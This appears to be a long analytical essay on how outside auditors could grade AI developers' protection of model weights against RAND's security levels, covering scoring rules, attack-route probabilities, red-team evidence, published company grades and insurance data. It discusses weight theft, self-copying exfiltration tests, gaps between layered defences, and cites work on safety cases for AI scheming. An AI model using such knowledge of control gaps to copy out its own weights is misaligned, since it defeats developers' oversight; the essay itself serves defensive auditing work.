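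Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the same report covers the company as of July 15, 2026, and calls that "quite a while" given the pace of change. He also credits Anthropic with revealing problems it did not have to disclose. That makes its reports more believable in general, but a company can be candid about its failures and still be wrong about who could break in.

An outsider who rates a developer "roughly SL3" should say whether the rating leaves out insiders, cloud copies of the weights or particular controls. Otherwise, it could refer to ASL-3, Google DeepMind's level 2+ or RAND's full benchmark, which differ on these points.

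Someone with access to the unredacted evidence could judge a claim better, but few outsiders have that access. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers, requests one. According to Zvi, the trust did not request one for the August report. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed the policy's main procedures.

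## Scoring a developer that meets part of a level

Most audits will find some of a level's controls in place and others missing or unclear. From SL2 upwards, each of RAND's benchmarks begins by requiring that the organisation "has implemented all controls from" the levels below. A developer that has every SL3 and SL4 control but is missing one SL2 control would therefore still be at SL1.

RAND qualifies the rule by noting that an organisation may achieve similar goals in a slightly different way, so a missing control is not always a failure. It also says that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because attacks from different categories "can often act as independent paths" to the weights. For example, a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed employee.

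RAND doesn't explain how to grade a developer that meets most of a level, so the auditor has to choose a scoring rule. That choice can affect the grade more than the evidence does.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose a developer claims SL3, and suppose for simplicity that SL3 consists of 90 controls, ten for each of RAND's nine categories of attack. The developer has all ten controls in eight categories but only four in the ninth, human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and similar attacks.

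| Scoring rule | What the auditor reports | Result for this developer |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Whether every control is in place | SL3 not met |
| Percentage | Controls in place divided by controls required | 84 of 90, or 93% |
| Weighted percentage | The same, with more important controls counting for more | 97% if human intelligence has 5% of the weight, 82% if it has 30% |
| Lowest category | The score of the weakest category | 40% |
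| Profile | All nine category scores, with no total | Eight scores of 100% and one of 40% |

All-or-nothing scoring is closest to RAND's text. It rewards a developer for finishing the list, including the dull controls from the lower levels. A developer can game it by stretching definitions, for instance by designating fewer systems as sensitive or insisting that an ordinary red team is "elite". Readers may also wrongly conclude that a developer missing one control is as exposed as one that has barely started.

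A plain percentage weights every control equally, so a developer can raise its score quickly by doing the cheap ones first. The cumulative rule makes this worse because controls from lower levels count toward higher ones. RAND's summary tables list 26 controls at SL1, then add 40 at SL2, 40 at SL3, 41 at SL4 and 17 at SL5. A developer with everything up to SL2 and nothing from SL3 has 66 of the 106 controls that SL3 requires, so it could claim to be 62% of the way to SL3. A developer with everything up to SL4 has 90% of the controls that SL5 requires.

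The auditor could count only the controls that each level adds, but the result would still depend on how RAND divided its list. RAND lists advanced red-teaming as one control with six parts. If the auditor counts the parts separately, hiring a good red team earns six points instead of one. However the auditor counts, readers are likely to assume that meeting 93% of the controls provides 93% of the protection.

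Weighting the controls is supposed to fix this, and the US defence scheme CMMC does a version of this in its point system. But someone has to choose the weights, and RAND's experts disagreed about which controls matter most. A developer can lobby for heavier weights on the controls it already has. In the example, the score moves from 82% to 97% without any change in security. Readers may also assume that the weights were measured, when they are one group's opinion.

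Scoring a developer by its lowest category fits RAND's point that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, and it rewards the developer for fixing its weakest category first. The auditor still needs a rule for scoring within each category. Physical access includes seven attack vectors, and a good average across them could hide an unprotected back door. Scoring all 38 vectors separately would avoid this, but the auditor would have to decide which controls block which vector, because RAND doesn't pair them. The developer could then argue that a control it already has belongs in its weakest category. Readers might also take a score of 40% to mean that the developer is weak in every category.

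A profile gives readers the most information. It credits a developer for each category and keeps any weak score visible, and the industrial security standard IEC 62443 also keeps separate scores. However, a company can publicize its eight perfect scores and put the ninth in an appendix, and readers may average the scores themselves. Publishing the profile also shows attackers which category to target first. The auditor could give the full profile to the developer and regulators, and publish only the lowest score without naming the category.

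### One open route to the weights

A score of 40% shows that the developer has a gap, but not how much the gap matters. A second example, again with invented numbers, gives a rough idea. Suppose each of the nine categories is a separate route to the weights, and an attacker who tries all of them has a 2% chance of success on each, regardless of what happens on the others. The chance that all nine attempts fail is 0.98⁹, or about 83%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 17%.

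If the developer leaves one route open, with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance rises to 1 − (0.98⁸ × 0.5), or about 57%. An auditor who counted categories would report that the developer had satisfied eight out of nine, or 89%.

More spending on the eight closed routes would hardly help. Halving the risk on each to 1% would lower the attacker's overall chance of success only from 57% to 54%. Even if the developer made all eight impossible, the attacker would still have a 50% chance through the open route. Closing that route to the same standard as the others would bring the overall chance back down to 17%.

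An auditor can't get a real estimate by putting RAND's feasibility scores into this formula, because they mostly describe single steps, not whole thefts.

### When the routes depend on each other

Attack routes are rarely independent. One login system may protect several of them, and one security team may watch them all. If the same mistake opens several routes, they tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than the formula gives. That chance is higher than the formula gives if each route tends to work when the others fail.

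Even if the auditor knows nothing about how the routes are related, the overall chance is at least the chance on the easiest route and at most the sum of the chances on all the routes.

| Case | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine routes at 2% | 2% | 17% | 18% |
| Eight routes at 2%, one at 50% | 50% | 57% | 66% |

When every route is well defended, the estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption, since the attacker's true chance of success could be as low as 2%. With one route open, that chance is at least 50% whether or not the assumption holds.

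These limits treat the chance on each route as fixed, but a gap in one category can also make other routes easier. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because many outsiders can hack an insider. If the open route in the example also raised three of the others from 2% to 10%, the overall chance would be about 67%.

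The formula can also overstate the risk, because it treats each category as a complete route when it may be only one step in a route. Suppose a bribed employee still has to get the weights past an output limit that stops nine attempts in ten. The chance of theft by that route falls from 50% to 5%, and the overall chance falls to about 19%. The lowest category score would still be 40%, which would be too harsh on a developer with a strong second layer of defence.

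The auditor should therefore trace what an attacker would still have to do after getting past the defenses in the weakest category. A useful report would give the highest level the developer fully meets, its score in each of the nine categories, and a short account of what an attacker exploiting each gap would still have to get past to reach the weights.

### Controls that are hard to mark

**A control may be in place for production but not for research.** Suppose a developer requires two people to approve access to the weights everywhere except in its research environment. The auditor should mark the control as not met and name the environment with the gap, rather than give 80% credit for covering four of RAND's five environments. A thief needs only one copy, and RAND warns that a less secure copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. A gap that affects only research on smaller models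 does not count, because RAND left that work out of its research environment.

RAND's allowance for "a slightly different way" lets a developer replace a measure with a compensating control, but RAND gives no test for accepting one. The auditor can start from the purpose of the original measure. For example, RAND suggests hourly sweeps at SL3, which are meant to find intruders who have already got inside. If a developer uses motion sensors instead, the auditor should accept them only if they cover the same rooms, would detect an OC3 intruder at least as quickly, and trigger a guard response that the auditor has tested.

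A compensating control must also be something the level doesn't already require. A developer that doesn't screen its staff might point to an interface that stops them from copying the weights. SL3 requires both, so accepting the interface in place of screening would count the interface twice. The substitute must also protect against the same attacks as the original, so faster software updates can't replace staff screening.

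Some controls serve several purposes, and a substitute may serve only some of them. Multiparty authorisation helps against both a bribed employee and a stolen password, while a fingerprint reader helps only against the stolen password. The auditor should treat the fingerprint reader as a partial replacement for multiparty authorisation and record that bribery remains uncovered. Listing all accepted substitutes separately would also let anyone who disagrees with one adjust the result.

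A control that is planned but not yet running should not count towards the current level, even if the developer has already paid for it, because it doesn't stop attackers today. The auditor can list it separately with its expected date. RAND's SL3 list contains one exception, the "future implementation" of CMMC Level 3. A credible plan could satisfy that item in 2024, but an auditor now has to check whether the requirements are final.

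A developer might put a higher-level control in place before finishing a lower level. For example, it might have SL4's hardware-enforced output limits but not SL2's hardware security keys for staff. The cumulative rule puts this developer at SL1, while a percentage score would include the SL4 control. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. But it also says that an organisation that needs to climb several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures early. The developer's order may therefore be sensible, but the auditor should still report SL1 and add that the output limits would slow down a thief who had phished an employee.

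Measures that nobody can implement yet should still count in a developer's score, because a missing measure helps an attacker whether or not the developer could have implemented it. Some of SL5's measures still needed development in 2024. Suppose that three of the 17 measures SL5 adds don't exist yet, and a developer has the other 14. The developer scores 82% if all 17 count, but 100% if the auditor marks the three "not applicable" and removes them from the total.

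The report can still distinguish controls that a developer has neglected from those it can't yet get. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* identifies requirements for which private companies' methods may fall short and government involvement may be necessary. SL4 includes confidential computing, but RAND requires it only "when available". If no suitable product exists, the developer hasn't broken the rule but still lacks the protection, so "not yet required" is a more accurate result than "met".

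### Published grades

Several outside groups publish grades for AI companies' safety, but their grades say little about how well the weights are protected.

The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C.

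The averages hide large differences. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems. The Future of Life Institute also says companies rarely disclose their investments in protecting model weights, so it can't assess them. Anthropic's C+ therefore doesn't measure weight security and can't support a claim about a RAND level.

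SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, does score security, but only as companies describe it in their published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores for "containment measures", meaning security against theft of the model or its escape, varied much more:

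- Amazon: 74%
- Microsoft: 49%
- Anthropic and OpenAI: 40% each
- Meta: 10%
- xAI and Naver: 0%

Amazon came first largely because its framework gives nearly three pages of detail on its security and names specific encryption standards. This doesn't show that Amazon's weights are safer than Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong security and a brief framework could score below one with weaker security and better documentation. They also score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. An auditor could use their work to find out what a company has promised, but would then have to test whether it kept the promise.

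RAND's levels count under a separate set of criteria, which cover whether a framework states how much security a model needs. Google DeepMind scored 75% for a qualitative security threshold and 50% for a quantitative one, in both cases partly because it cites RAND's levels. The quantitative score is generous, since RAND quantifies the attacker's staff and budget but not how often the defence should succeed. The top qualitative score, 90%, went to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

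SaferAI's scoring method allows something similar to compensating controls. When a company can reach the same objective in different ways, SaferAI sometimes takes the higher of the scores. For instance, a company that doesn't run rigorous evaluations itself can get full marks by having outsiders run them. This works when either option meets the objective on its own. It wouldn't work for SL3's measures against gangs and its measures against insiders, because a developer needs both.

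SaferAI's scores are also becoming outdated. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. The Future of Life Institute dates the latest update of SaferAI's ratings to July 2026.

AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard that Stein-Perlman runs, comes closer to RAND's scale. Its security category scores companies on whether they are preparing to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions". RAND describes the attackers in SL5 almost exactly this way. In the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic scored 3%, and the other five companies scored zero. These scores measure preparation for a future threat, so they don't show whether a company had reached SL2 or SL3.

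Security accounts for 12% of the total on AI Lab Watch, so a company could score zero on it and still get 88% overall. Anthropic's security score of 3% contributed less than half a percentage point to its total of 27%, the highest of the seven companies. Stein-Perlman says the scores and weights are largely judgment calls and that he endorses the words more than the numbers.

In his August 2025 essay, Stein-Perlman used RAND's levels directly. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. He found Google DeepMind's claim to have SL2 "totally credible", but SL2 didn't seem enough to him. He considered Anthropic's claim adequate if true, except that it excluded many insiders. He found xAI's claim to be secure against motivated non-state attackers "very implausible".

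OpenAI had not said which attackers it could stop, and he guessed that its security was "slightly above SL2". RAND's cumulative rule has no grade between SL2 and SL3, so an auditor who reached the same view would have to confirm every control up to SL2, report SL2, and list the SL3 controls that OpenAI also had.

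## Whether having the controls shows resistance to the named attacker

A developer could have every SL3 control in place and still lose its weights to a criminal gang. To get from "the listed controls are present" to "an OC3 operation would probably fail", an auditor needs four things to be true:

- The list covers every practical route to the weights.
- Each control works, as the developer has set it up, against the attack it should stop.
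- The controls work together and leave no gaps between them.
- The attackers who turn up are no stronger than RAND's description of OC3.

Ordinary audits mostly check whether each control works. If an auditor is 90% sure of each of the argument's four points, given the ones before it, the argument supports its conclusion with only about 66% confidence (0.9⁴).

### Where the inference can break

Nevo and colleagues assume that RAND's list of 38 attack vectors omits others "as yet unknown to security experts", particularly among state actors. Since RAND expects the unknown vectors to come mainly from states, the omission is a smaller problem at SL3 than at SL4 or SL5. RAND also scored each vector in isolation, so the scores don't account for an attacker's skill at combining them.

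A control can work as specified and still leave a lot of risk. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), RAND's lead author imagines a company where 50 employees can read the weights. Even if the chief executive is 98% confident in each of them, the chance that at least one leaks the weights is almost two-thirds. The same calculation for the 20 people whom SL3 allows to make copies gives 33%. The cap on numbers alone leaves that risk, but other SL3 controls, such as requiring several people to approve each copy, should reduce it.

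Sometimes the people who write a requirement don't know whether it is strong enough. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires two encryption devices in series on a link between sites, and an auditor can confirm that a developer has them. But the standard also lists as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand state attackers at all, even with several such devices.

Gaps between controls are harder to find because each control can pass its own test. Suppose a developer requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, each logging in with a hardware key. If one IT administrator can issue new keys for anyone, an attacker who takes over that administrator's account can supply both approvals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that attackers can adapt and get through the holes in each layer of defence. It recommends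 making simulated attacks a core part of security audits instead of relying only on checklists.

No audit can establish who will attack. A gang might have $3 million instead of the assumed $1 million, or a state might take an interest in a model that the developer had protected only against criminals. When RAND analyses states, it also mostly assumes a foreign government working in secret. It warns that protecting model weights will be much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within their borders. The auditor therefore has to state which attacker the finding assumes.

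### Why a missing control says more than a present one

Control lists still have advantages. Checking a list costs far less than simulating an attack, a second auditor can repeat the check, and readers can compare two developers or the same developer a year apart. The result of a simulated attack depends much more on who carries it out.

A list of controls is also useful for exposing weakness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of the developers able to stop an OC3 operation use hardware security keys, and that 60% of those unable to stop one use them too. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a particular developer could stop the operation should become only 61% confident after learning that it has the keys, but should drop to 11% after learning that it lacks them.

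This asymmetry holds for controls that nearly every secure developer would have. It is weaker for honeypots, which many of RAND's experts think don't work. A full set of controls is better evidence than a single control, but the evidence doesn't strengthen in proportion to their number, because a company with a capable security team tends to have many of them.

The evidence also gets weaker once developers know that auditors will use the list. Suppose that insecure developers start buying hardware keys to pass, and the share of them with keys rises from 60% to 90%. If a reader starts out 50% confident that a developer is secure, learning that it has the keys now raises that only to 51%, and learning that it lacks them lowers it to 33%. The check has become much less informative whether a developer passes or fails, even though every auditor carries it out correctly.

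In an online forum discussion about protecting advanced AI, a commenter who had worked in formal security objected more broadly that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, when even perfect enforcement would not help if the policy were wrong. The commenter had also often seen organisations refuse the measures that high assurance required, adopt a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent.

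The other person replied that they meant an outcome, namely that a top-priority state operation would probably fail. This is a fair defence of RAND's definitions, which also describe outcomes, but it doesn't help an auditor who checks only the benchmark, because it gives no reason to think the controls produce that outcome. When asked for a better strategy, the critic leaned towards limiting the damage after a theft, but doubted that developers would prepare for a theft, since they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

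### The parts of RAND's benchmarks that test outcomes

The criticism applies less to some parts of the benchmarks, because from SL2 upwards RAND also wants people to attack the system.

| Level | Attacks that RAND's benchmark adds | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews and attacks the system before the developer considers it secure | None required |
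| SL3 | The security team attacks the system continuously, testers try to get into the buildings, and an elite outside team attacks with access to the design, the code and employee credentials | 2 |
| SL4 | The outside team has a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services; software and people try to move data out of the protected area | 4 |
| SL5 | A dedicated team of top specialists searches for zero-days that could affect the system | 8 |

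At SL3, the credentials and code let the outside team start from a position that a real attacker might need months to reach. This makes the test more severe and partly makes up for the team's limited time. It also covers attacks by employees who already have access, which a test from outside the network would miss.

The attempts to move data out at SL4 start even further inside the developer's systems. In the automated version, the developer places software inside the protected area that tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In the manual version, a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for creative ways to get information out. If skilled people with control of that server can't extract the weights, the developer has some protection even against a break-in that nobody foresaw. Such a result is much better evidence than the presence of controls on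 entry, although it doesn't cover physical theft of the server.

RAND doesn't set a pass mark for most of these tests. It doesn't specify how long the outside team should have, how many attempts it should make, or whether a developer has reached the level if the team breaks in and the developer then fixes the flaw. An auditor should agree on these points with the developer before the test starts. Otherwise, the developer can describe any result as a success, including a break-in that "led to valuable improvements".

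### Independent layers

RAND is stricter about layers of defence. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely. Hardware that caps output is a possible example, because it slows a thief who already controls the server. Reviewers test each layer alone, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the system's security. A team that beats one of SL3's two layers therefore counts as having beaten the system, even if the other layer would have kept it from the weights.

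This rule can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. To show that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of getting through two layers, an auditor testing the whole system would need 59 failed attempts, by the same calculation that gave a sample of 59 software updates. If the layers fail independently, the auditor only has to show that each one gives way at most 22% of the time, because 0.22 × 0.22 is just under 5%. That takes 12 failed attempts on each layer, or 24 in total, with slightly less confidence because both results have to be right.

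The saving depends on the layers failing independently in the statistical sense, which RAND's definition does not require. Two layers could each work without the other yet run on the same operating system, and one zero-day in that system would then open both. The table assumes that an attacker has a 20% chance of beating any one layer. Its last column adds a 5% chance that the attacker can defeat every layer at once.

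| Layers | Chance of beating all of them, if independent | Same, with a 5% chance of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (SL3) | 4% | 8.8% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.0003% | 5.0% |

If the layers share a weakness, going from four to eight adds almost no protection. An auditor should therefore count and test the layers, but also look for what they have in common, such as suppliers, administrators, software and login systems. Testing the layers one at a time will not reveal a shared weakness that the testers don't know about, because they will miss it in every layer.

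### What a run of failed attacks can prove

The calculation behind the figure of 59 works for any number of failed attacks. If each of ten independent attempts to steal the weights has a probability *s* of success, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − *s*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *s* is about 26%. If all ten do fail, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 26%, but can't rule out a rate of one in five.

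The table gives this upper bound for different numbers of attempts. The last column shows the result if the true rate equaled the bound and ten real attackers tried.

| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
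| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Even 59 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a 40% chance that at least one of the next ten operations gets the weights. That figure is a worst case, and the true chance could be far lower. An auditor who has also found good controls has reason to think it is, but that reason comes from the auditor's judgement about the controls, not from the failed attacks.

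Auditors also have to count attempts correctly. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, analyses attempts to make AI models produce harmful output, but the reasoning also applies to break-ins. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on what the last one revealed, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different operator who knows nothing about the first. If a red team tries 400 techniques over three months and fails, it has therefore completed one failed trial, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. The same applies to SL4's automated software, because even if it ran every hour for a year, it would try the same routes each time.

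At RAND's budget ceilings, 59 real campaigns would cost $59 million for OC3, $590 million for OC4 and $59 billion for OC5. The developer would also keep changing its system during the testing, so the early campaigns would have tested a system that no longer existed.

Some failed attacks shouldn't count as evidence of resistance. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on attacking AI agents, points out that an attack that never arrived, or that ran out of time, doesn't show that the target resisted it. *Future-Back Threat Modeling* (2025) similarly distinguishes a failed test from one that nobody could observe well enough to interpret. If a red team gives up because its rented server went down, the auditor should record the campaign as inconclusive. The auditor also needs records that show whether any data left, because the developer's alarms may have missed it.

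A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one because it proves that a route existed on that date. After the developer closes the route, a retest can show that the fix works, but the developer can no longer cite the earlier failed attacks as a clean record. An auditor who reports "ten failed attempts" should also report any earlier successful ones and what changed in between.

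Developers may also cite the absence of known thefts of their weights, which is weak evidence of resistance because nobody outside the attackers' organisations knows how many attackers have seriously tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND adds that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them.

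### When the testers are weaker than the attacker

The upper bounds apply only to the kind of team that carried out the test. If ten student teams fail to break in, the auditor can put an upper bound of 26% on the success rate of student teams, but needs a separate argument to conclude anything about a crime syndicate.

Kaur's analysis shows that a failed attack is good evidence only if the testing team would probably have succeeded against a badly protected system and failed against a well-protected one. The table starts from even odds that the developer is badly or well protected. Its first two pairs of success rates are Kaur's illustrations, and the third is invented to represent a team much weaker than the attacker.

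| Team | Success against a badly protected system | Success against a well-protected system | Chance that the developer is badly protected after one failed campaign | Failed campaigns needed to bring that chance to about 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 10% | 3 |
| Strong, but beats almost everyone | 90% | 85% | 40% | 12 |
| Weak | 5% | 1% | 49% | 112 |

One failed campaign by the weak team lowers the reader's estimate from 50% to 49%. A failed campaign by the team that beats almost everyone is weaker evidence than the team's skill suggests, because its rare failures might be bad luck. The target of about 1% comes from Kaur's example of a regulator who considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

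To use this method, the auditor needs to know the team's success rates. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a target with a known weakness. For weights, the developer could build a copy of its system with dummy weights, plant several serious flaws and see whether the team finds them. If the team misses most of them, its failure against the real system is little evidence that the system is secure. The team's success rate against systems that are good enough is harder to measure, because people would first have to agree on which systems those are.

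At SL3, a good commercial team with access to code and credentials may nearly match the attacker's capability. At SL4 and SL5, the attacker is a state or has a state's help. A private team can't plant flaws that only a foreign intelligence agency knows how to use, so it has no positive control for the methods that matter most. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a motivated state's effort and resources are difficult to simulate.

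Auditors can't legitimately carry out some attacks. An auditor can send fake phishing emails but can't threaten an engineer's family to see whether the engineer gives in. SL4 includes occasional integrity tests of employees, but RAND says it is unclear how well these predict behaviour. For extortion, armed break-ins and pressure from investors, the auditor has to judge resistance by looking at the controls and reasoning about how they would work.

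If three contractors with $50,000 reach the weights of a developer that claims SL4, however, the claim is almost certainly wrong. Weak tests can therefore refute a claim to resist attacks by states, though they do very little to confirm one.

### Putting a number on the levels

RAND doesn't give probabilities in its definitions, so an auditor has to decide what "can likely thwart" means before testing an SL3 claim. If "likely" means more than half the time, five OC3 campaigns that all fail would support the claim at 95% confidence, but if it means 90% of the time, the auditor would need 29.

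In the forum discussion, the commenter who defended the outcome reading suggested that SL5 roughly corresponds to an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. The critic replied that no measures could provide that much protection against one of a state's top overall priorities. The commenter later explained that they meant one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year, in line with RAND's OC5. The critic still didn't think it reasonable to expect a file in regular use to stay safe from such an attack for two years.

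The commenter's figure is stricter than RAND's SL5 wording, which requires only a credible claim about "most" operations, and "most" could mean 51%. Unlike RAND's wording, the commenter's version also has a time limit, which makes it clearer what would count as a failure.

The commenter's figure covers one effort by one state. If three states each made such an effort in the same two years, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all three failed would be 51% to 73%. Anyone who quotes a probability for SL5 should therefore say how many efforts it covers.

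Testing can't confirm the figure. Showing an 80% chance of resistance at 95% confidence would take 14 OC5 operations that all failed, and showing 90% would take 29. Each operation would take two years and cost up to $1 billion, so the 14 would cost up to $14 billion and take 28 years if run one after another, and the 29 would cost up to $29 billion and take 58 years. Since nobody can measure the quantity the two commenters disagreed about, an auditor who repeats either view should present it as a judgement.

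### Arguing for resistance in a security case

Since neither the controls nor the failed attacks are enough alone, a developer could combine them in a security assurance case. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020), a survey of the approach, describes such a case as a structured argument that a system is secure, backed by evidence such as test results and monitoring reports. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and states the context and assumptions. The idea comes from safety engineering, where carmakers, for example, use similar cases to show they comply with a safety standard.

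The written assumptions in a security case are the most useful part for an auditor. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) gives the example of assuming that attackers can't physically reach the system. A reader can see and dispute that assumption in a security case, but a control list would leave it unstated.

A case for an SL3 claim could use the four conditions at the start of this section:

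| Smaller claim | Evidence | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The defences cover every practical route | A map of every copy of the weights and every way to reach it; routes that red teams found outside RAND's list | No OC3 attacker knows a route that is missing from the map |
| Each control works | Settings, logs and direct tests over the audit period | The controls keep working after the audit |
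| The controls work together | Full attack campaigns and separate tests of each layer | The layers share no weakness that the testers missed |
| The attackers are OC3 or weaker | Reports on known groups and the developer's own incident records | Nobody stronger tries |

Existing proposals for AI haven't supplied this argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that an AI system won't cause harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of that safety case assumes that nobody steals the model and runs it without safeguards. For that assumption, the paper refers readers to RAND's 2024 report, which recommends security measures but doesn't show that they would stop the attackers.

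A security case can also have the same weaknesses as a checklist. Developers often build one from a list of security requirements, and *Cross-project Classification of Security-related Requirements* (2020) notes that the quality of the case suffers if the list is incomplete. A developer that simply turned RAND's SL3 controls into claims would produce a more persuasive document with the same gaps. The auditor should therefore ask the red team to look for flaws in the argument, starting with its assumptions, as well as in the system.

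At SL3, a good case could justify a cautious positive finding. For example, the auditor might conclude that a single OC3 operation would more likely than not fail, given the stated assumptions. At SL5, the developer would have little evidence about secret attack methods or how its staff would respond to real threats, so the case would consist largely of assumptions.

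## Evidence from other industries on controls and breaches

A developer that argues it meets SL3 has to claim, among other things, that its controls work against real criminals. Insurers can test a version of that claim because they know which controls their customers say they have and which customers later report an incident. Their data cover ordinary companies and breaches, but many of the controls also appear on RAND's lists.

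*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that measured how well security controls work. It found that no authority collects this evidence and ranks the controls. Across the studies, attack surface management (finding and reducing the systems that outsiders can reach) consistently ranked first and prompt patching second. Woods and Seymour are both affiliated with Coalition, which sells cyber insurance.

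### Questionnaire answers and insurance claims

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. An incident was either a claim or a "notice of circumstances", which warns the insurer about an event that might lead to a claim. For each control, the study calculated the ratio of the incident rate among companies without it to the rate among companies with it.

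| Control | Companies that have it | Ratio | Related item on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 96% | 5.58 | Wrong configuration, an attack vector from SL1 |
| Managing administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 | Expanding illegitimate access, an attack vector from SL1 |
| Seven-day target for patching high-severity flaws | 24% | 2.19 | Update deadlines at SL2 and SL3 |
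| Test phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | Test phishing emails at SL2 |
| Seven-day target for patching critical flaws | 53% | 1.57 | Update deadlines at SL2 and SL3 |
| Multifactor authentication for remote login, administrators and sensitive data | Not given | 1.44 | Multifactor authentication at SL1 |

The ratio for hardening is uncertain because only 4% of companies lacked it and Marsh McLennan doesn't give the sample size. About 9.6% of all the companies had an incident. If that rate and the 96% adoption rate describe the same companies, about 8% of those with hardening had an incident, against 45% of those without it, and about four in five incidents hit companies that had hardening. In a sample of 500, 20 companies would have lacked hardening and about nine of them would have had an incident, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 8.

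The 2025 edition reports smaller differences. Its sample covered thousands of organisations, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material incident. Each additional 25% of computers with endpoint detection, which watches devices for signs of an attack, is associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach.

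In RAND's step from SL1 to SL2, staff move from ordinary multifactor authentication to hardware keys that resist phishing. Marsh found that companies with phishing-resistant authentication were 9% less likely to have a breach than companies with the ordinary kind. If 100 in every 1,000 companies with the ordinary kind had a breach, 91 in every 1,000 with the phishing-resistant kind would. The gain is modest, but hardware keys might matter more to a company whose attackers want one particular file.

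### Why the ratios can mislead

Careful companies tend to have many controls, so one control can look effective because of the others used with it. Marsh McLennan considered each control separately and warns readers not to add or multiply the ratios. For example, the rehearsals in the 2025 edition mainly prepare a company for what happens after a break-in, and Marsh attributes the lower breach rate among companies that hold them to better habits and stronger controls elsewhere.

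The patching results may have the same cause. A fast patching target for high-severity flaws is more strongly associated with fewer incidents than a fast target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous. Companies that patch high-severity flaws within a week presumably patch critical ones quickly too, so the patching itself may explain part of the difference. But these companies are also probably the most diligent in the sample.

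Confounding can also make a useful control look harmful. Requiring multifactor authentication for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, so companies that did this had about 18% more incidents than those that didn't. Marsh McLennan takes this to mean that partial use doesn't help. It could also mean that companies that had more to lose, or had recently been breached, were quicker to adopt the control.

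Companies also have a reason to overstate their controls, because insurers use their answers to help set prices and decide whether to refuse cover. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models insurers that check a policyholder's controls only after an incident. Overstated answers make a control look less effective than it is. Suppose a control cuts the chance of an incident from 10% to 5%, half of companies have it, and a fifth of the others wrongly say they do. Companies that say they lack the control would then be about 1.7 times as likely to have an incident as those that say they have it, instead of twice as likely. An auditor who has confirmed that a control is in place therefore has better information than an insurer that relied on companies' answers.

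Some insurers avoid relying on companies' honesty by scanning their systems from outside. NAIC (2024), the association of US insurance regulators, circulated slides that list a study by Gallagher Re based on scans and one by At-Bay based on scans and questionnaires. Scans can't show whether two people approve access to a file.

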